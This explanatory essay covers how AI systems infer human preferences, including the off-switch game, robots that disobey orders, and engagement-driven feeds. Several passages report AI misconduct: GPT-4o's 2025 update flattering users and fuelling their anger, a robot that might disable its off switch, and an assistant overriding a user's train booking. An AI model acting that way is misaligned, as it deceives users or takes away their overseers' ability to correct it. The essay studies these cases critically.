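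The sequel also proves that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, some reward functions that are almost opposite lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, at β = 1, one of the two commuters takes the back road 50.25 percent of the time and the other 49.75 percent, so a tiny error in the model could make a machine confuse them. This is the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's distance, because that distance doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are, but it would lower either commuter's reward by only 0.01 a trip.

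The two groups reach different conclusions mainly because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which excludes problems like the café. They also average over possible data sets, whereas Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that a designer might avoid some of their results by considering fewer reward functions, provided the true one is among them.

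A learner can reasonably assume that its list of possibilities is complete when the unknown is the position of a landing pad, and perhaps when it is a driver's route. That assumption is much harder to justify for preferences over whole lives, because nobody can list the things a person might care about and be confident that nothing is missing.

### Better predictions of what people choose

The simulations used simple formulas for bias, and psychologists now have far better predictors of human choice. The most ambitious is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the results of 160 psychological experiments, described in plain English. The experiments included more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the model's size.

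Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choices these participants made, compared with 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and 57 percent for models that psychologists designed for each task. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments it had not trained on. In one, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, and the training data included no experiments with exactly three options. Centaur gave their choices a typical probability of 66 percent, while the psychologists' model gave them 38 percent, little better than guessing. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur improved only slightly on Llama, from about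 15 to 19 percent.

Predicting choices doesn't require a correct account of how people make them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about it. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, partly because its internal workings became better at predicting brain activity after training. This is some evidence of similarity, but it falls far short of showing that Centaur reasons as people do.

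A study of shopping shows how similar choices can hide different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They used an economic theory in which the value of a product is

*u* = α_Q · quality − α_P · price,

and the setting changes the weights α_Q and α_P. In a farm shop, for example, people think of jam as a treat and give more weight to quality. In a convenience store, they think of it as a staple and give more weight to price.

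Like people, all 12 models chose the expensive product more often when the description suggested a treat. But in the ten models whose weights on quality and price Sun and colleagues could measure, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and description showed both the expected rise in sensitivity to quality and the expected fall in sensitivity to price. The models' choices mostly shifted in the same direction as people's, but usually without the trade-off that the theory uses to explain the shift. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence of a difference from people only if the theory is right about people.

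Without special training, a language model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that an early Llama model predicted people's choices between gambles poorly unless it had trained on such choices. Newer models that reason before they answer often choose more consistently than people. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), they maximise expected gains unless given other instructions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that a four-parameter formula predicts their choices between gambles almost perfectly, while people were far less consistent, especially about losses.

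However, more consistent choices are not always more rational. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models followed expected value closely, but all of them distorted probabilities more than people did. A developer who used any of these models' choices in place of a person's would build in a bias the person may not have.

Even a perfect predictor would not solve the problem of inferring preferences, because it would give a machine the person's policy π, which the machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already has. A perfect version of Centaur would predict that a shopper buys the expensive jam in the farm shop and the cheap one in the convenience store. To buy jam for her, an assistant would still have to decide which choice reflects the trade-off she really wants to make.

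Centaur's training data might be more useful for this purpose than the model's predictions. In many of the experiments, participants chose among options that gave rewards, so researchers have a good idea of what they were trying to get. One of Shah and colleagues' methods needs tasks with known rewards like these to learn a planner. But the method would also have to assume that people plan their lives the same way they play for points in an experiment.

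## When a machine should follow what people choose

Suppose an AI assistant has concluded that a shopper is happiest with the cheap jam, but she asks for the expensive one. Buying the cheap jam anyway serves her better if the assistant is right, but if it is wrong, it has overruled her and bought the jam she likes less. Whether it should do as she says depends on how often each of them is wrong and how much harm their mistakes do.

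Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which two players, a person and a machine, both earn the person's reward. The person knows her reward function but may act on it badly. The machine starts with probabilities for what she might want and updates them when she acts or gives an order. Because both players share the same reward, the machine has a reason to disobey only when it predicts that her order would serve her badly.

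### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small assistance game. A robot is considering one action. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of cancelling a magazine that Alice hasn't opened for months. It believes that cancelling is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. If it acts at once, the expected value is

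0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If it waits and Alice judges perfectly, she allows the good cancellation and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The robot gains 0.4 by waiting, all from the cases in which Alice switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for that person. Alice's decision is valuable because it depends on what the action is worth. If lightning instead had an even chance of stopping the robot, whatever the action was worth, waiting for the storm to pass would yield only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

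Now suppose Alice makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the cancellation is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − *e*,

which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if Alice errs less often than it would. If it were 95 percent sure that she wanted to cancel, it should wait only if she errs less than one time in twenty.

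Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be nearly certain that the child should get there safely, and the child is a poor judge of driving, so showing her a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

People may also err less when more is at stake, as the Boltzmann model assumes. At β = 1, Alice errs 27 percent of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, so waiting yields about 0.33. If the action is worth +5 or −5, she errs less than 1 percent of the time, so waiting yields about 2.97, while acting yields 1. The model therefore makes deference look best for important decisions. A robot that relied on it would misjudge people who choose worst when a decision is both important and unfamiliar, as many employees seem to do with health insurance.

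For a robot whose belief about the action's value *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′(*U*) is how fast that probability rises with *U*. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit that comes from her corrections depending on what the action is worth. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random.

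With a perfect judge and μ = 1, the gain from waiting is 0.40 at σ = 2, 0.08 at σ = 1 and only 0.004 at σ = 0.5. A robot that has learned a lot about Alice thus has little reason to wait, and a small chance that she errs could remove that reason. Keeping the robot unsure would give it more reason to wait, but in simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value for the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

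The pattern of a person's errors matters as well as their number. If Alice approves every request without reading it, waiting yields 0.2, the same as acting, so her approval doesn't protect her. If she refuses everything, waiting yields 0. Tom may judge whether his phone should lock at midnight worse than Alice does in either case, because he is most likely to refuse on nights when the videos are most tempting and he most needs sleep. If the chance that he allows the lock falls as its value to him rises, π′ is negative and waiting is never the best option.

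*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It also argues that the normal and Boltzmann assumptions are typically unrealistic. But a robot can use the general solution only if it knows how the person errs, and it can't learn that from her behaviour alone.

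The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

### Orders and incomplete models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a long series of orders from a person. One always obeys, and the other estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what is best by that estimate. If the second robot has the right model of her and makes the best use of its evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when she errs more, but it also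 takes longer to learn her preferences.

Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong model of the person. A wrong β does no harm if the robot picks the preferences that make her orders most probable, because the error only rescales those preferences. It can do harm if the robot combines her orders with prior beliefs, because β then determines how far an order can shift those beliefs.

Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous. Suppose a travel assistant considers only price and journey time, and assumes that nobody likes to pay more or arrive later. Alice is afraid of flying, so she tells it to book a train ticket, although the train is slower and more expensive. No weighting of price against time makes the train the better choice, so the assistant books the flight. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of preferences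 in its model would make that order the best one.

In their simulations, robots whose models of human preferences left out relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether fear of flying matters should therefore include it in the model.

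A robot can also test whether its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and check after each one whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to take the ordered action. If the model is complete, they nearly always should. If they often didn't, the robot kept obeying. It did better than a robot without this test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

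The check would probably catch Alice's train ticket, but it wouldn't catch Tom's late nights, because a model that includes the pleasure of watching videos fits them well. The simulated people also made only random errors. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

### Feeds that follow attention

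Social media platforms already follow people's behaviour on a large scale. They predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and show her those. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can fail users even if the platform's only aim is to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

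Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as the real ones. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, the impulsive part carries on to another item with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. On average,

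items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective part doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 for Tom, so he wants to watch five videos on an average night. As the platform makes its videos more moreish, the model predicts:

| Moreishness *p* | Videos watched | Benefit to Tom |
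|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes only how much Tom watches, so each change looks like an improvement until he suddenly quits. Viewing peaks at 15 videos, when *p* is 10/11 and Tom's benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can change only the moreishness of its content.

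Longer viewing can also be good for him. If the videos hold his interest for longer and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with no moreishness, he watches ten and the benefit doubles to 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to 5/6, he also watches ten, but the benefit falls to 5. A machine can't tell these cases apart by the length of his sessions.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a fair guide to how much users benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise, a platform that maximises engagement may choose content that is too moreish, or content that takes longer to satisfy people and is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

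An audit of Twitter suggests that users sometimes engage with posts they would rather not see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

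The selected tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users liked the selected tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the selected political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

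The audit therefore shows that engagement is a poor guide to what users say they want in politics, where the algorithm favoured angry posts, but it doesn't show that ranking by engagement is worse than not ranking at all. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on users' political hostility over up to three months.

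### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her business plan before she knows whether the plan is any good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how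 people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of its checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

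This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. It also describes several changes that may have worked together, so it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. But releasing the update was a clear case of following what people chose, since the company put users' immediate approval above its testers' doubts.

### Asking, informing and nudging

One response is to learn from people's considered judgements. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty they had rated, that they said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's algorithm had selected. But the difference came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same.

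People may thus want, on reflection, to hear mainly from those who agree with them. A platform that overrode this wish would need some reason other than its users' preferences. When a user rated several tweets equally, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The pool held only twenty tweets, so users might have welcomed polite opponents if it had included more of them.

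Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted. For example, if satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

A second response is to help people see the consequences of their decisions before they act. Russell favours what he calls preference-neutral aids, which help people make decisions that match their own preferences without steering those preferences. He suggests aids that highlight a decision's long-term consequences and teach people to recognise their early signs.

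At half past eleven, Tom's phone could show him how he rated the mornings after his last ten late nights. If he then went to bed, that would be some evidence that staying up had been a mistake. If he watched another film anyway, a machine would have more reason to think he really preferred the film. The reminder would therefore help Tom and give the machine better evidence about his preferences.

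Such an aid is hard to make completely neutral, because somebody has to choose which consequences to show. An app that reminded Tom of the best films he had seen after midnight would be just as truthful. People may also ignore the information, as raters do when they skip the small print. The method works best where one fact decides the choice, as it would for a commuter who has the journey times wrong.

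Sunstein and Thaler recommend nudging, which means arranging choices so that people choose better, without forbidding or taxing anything. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Russell objects that each nudge relies on somebody's definition of a better life. He also points out that if people keep saving after the nudge is removed, the nudge has changed either how they decide or what they want, and probably both.

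Nudges also make behaviour harder to interpret. If Alice stays in a pension plan that she was put in by default, an observer learns little about how much she values her retirement. A machine that nudged people and then learned from what they did could mistake its own influence for their preferences.

Some nudges interfere very little. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss feeds that include reminders to take a break, which they model as items that have little value or moreishness and hardly satisfy a user's interest. Suppose one in ten items in Tom's feed is a reminder, with *v* = 0, *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.99. In their model, a mixed feed's properties are the weighted averages of its items' properties. If the videos have a moreishness of 0.9, the reminders cut Tom's average session from 14 items to just under 10 and raise the benefit to him from 1 to about 5. If the videos aren't moreish at all,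 the reminders only reduce the benefit from 10 to about 9.4. A platform that didn't know whether its videos were moreish would risk little by adding reminders.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate and agree on its standards. An AI tutor and an AI travel agent would have different standards, as their human counterparts do.

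They accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They doubt that these functions suit assistants that help someone with many parts of her life over many years. Her preferences may be incomplete, depend on the situation or change with time. An assistant could try to satisfy the preferences she would have if she were better informed, but this doesn't help if those preferences also change, or if an addictive environment has shaped them.

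In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, a good assistant would therefore admit when it was unsure what Alice wanted, and wouldn't assume that her preferences in one setting applied in another. If she had to choose between the library and the mine and couldn't rank them, it would help her understand both without pretending to know which was better. It would recognise that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and would let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people's interests.

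Developers already do something like this, in their view. When a company asks raters which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless, the raters judge how well each answer meets a standard, not which one they would personally like to receive. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a standard, so a user can press it just because an answer pleased her.

The GPT-4o case shows that a written standard is not enough. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the update was sycophantic anyway, partly because OpenAI didn't require models to pass a test for it before release. One standard may also suit some users badly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI accepted that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

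Role standards reduce the need for a model of human error but don't remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. A travel assistant required to respect Alice's values must still work out whether she asked for the train because she is afraid of flying or because she misread the timetable. The advantage of a standard is that it can specify what the assistant should do when it can't tell, such as asking her.

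### The charge of paternalism

A critic could object that a machine that acts on what people would want on reflection makes decisions that are theirs to make. Even if the machine is right about the cheap jam, the shopper may resent an assistant that ignores her.

Part of this objection fits easily into the off-switch game. The calculation for Alice's magazine includes only whether cancelling is good for her. If she also minds when the robot acts without asking, and this lowers the value of acting by 0.1, to 0.1, then waiting is better as long as she errs less than half the time. But some critics would reject this repair because they think people have a right to make their own mistakes, which a machine may not override just because the expected benefit exceeds some threshold.

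Defenders of nudges can reply that influence is often unavoidable. A feed has to put some post first, and a cafeteria has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front. This is a good reply where no arrangement is neutral, but it doesn't justify buying the cheap jam for someone who has clearly asked for the other one.

A person's own standards might also justify a machine in overriding their choice. If Tom regrets his late nights and has set his phone to lock at midnight, it can refuse to unlock when he asks, much as the crew refused to untie Ulysses. This justification is weaker when the person hasn't asked for help. Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no settled preference behind a choice between cake and fruit. If they are right, a machine designed to serve the chooser's real preference may be imposing one.

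The best practical argument for obedience is that the machine can be wrong. The travel assistant whose model left out fear of flying could explain Alice's order only as a mistake, so it was certain that she should take the plane. A gap in a machine's model can thus make it both more confident and less obedient. Its builders may also have interests that differ from the user's. An assistance game assumes that the machine's only reward is the person's reward, but a company that sells advertising gains when Tom stays up.

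These considerations favour asking and informing people over overruling them, at least for competent adults and decisions they can reverse. The toddler in the car is different because she can't judge the danger and a mistake could kill her. Requests to hurt someone else are also different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an assistant try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and refuse if the user asks it to harm others directly. Refusing isn't paternalistic, because it protects the other person, and it doesn't depend on whether the user would regret the request.
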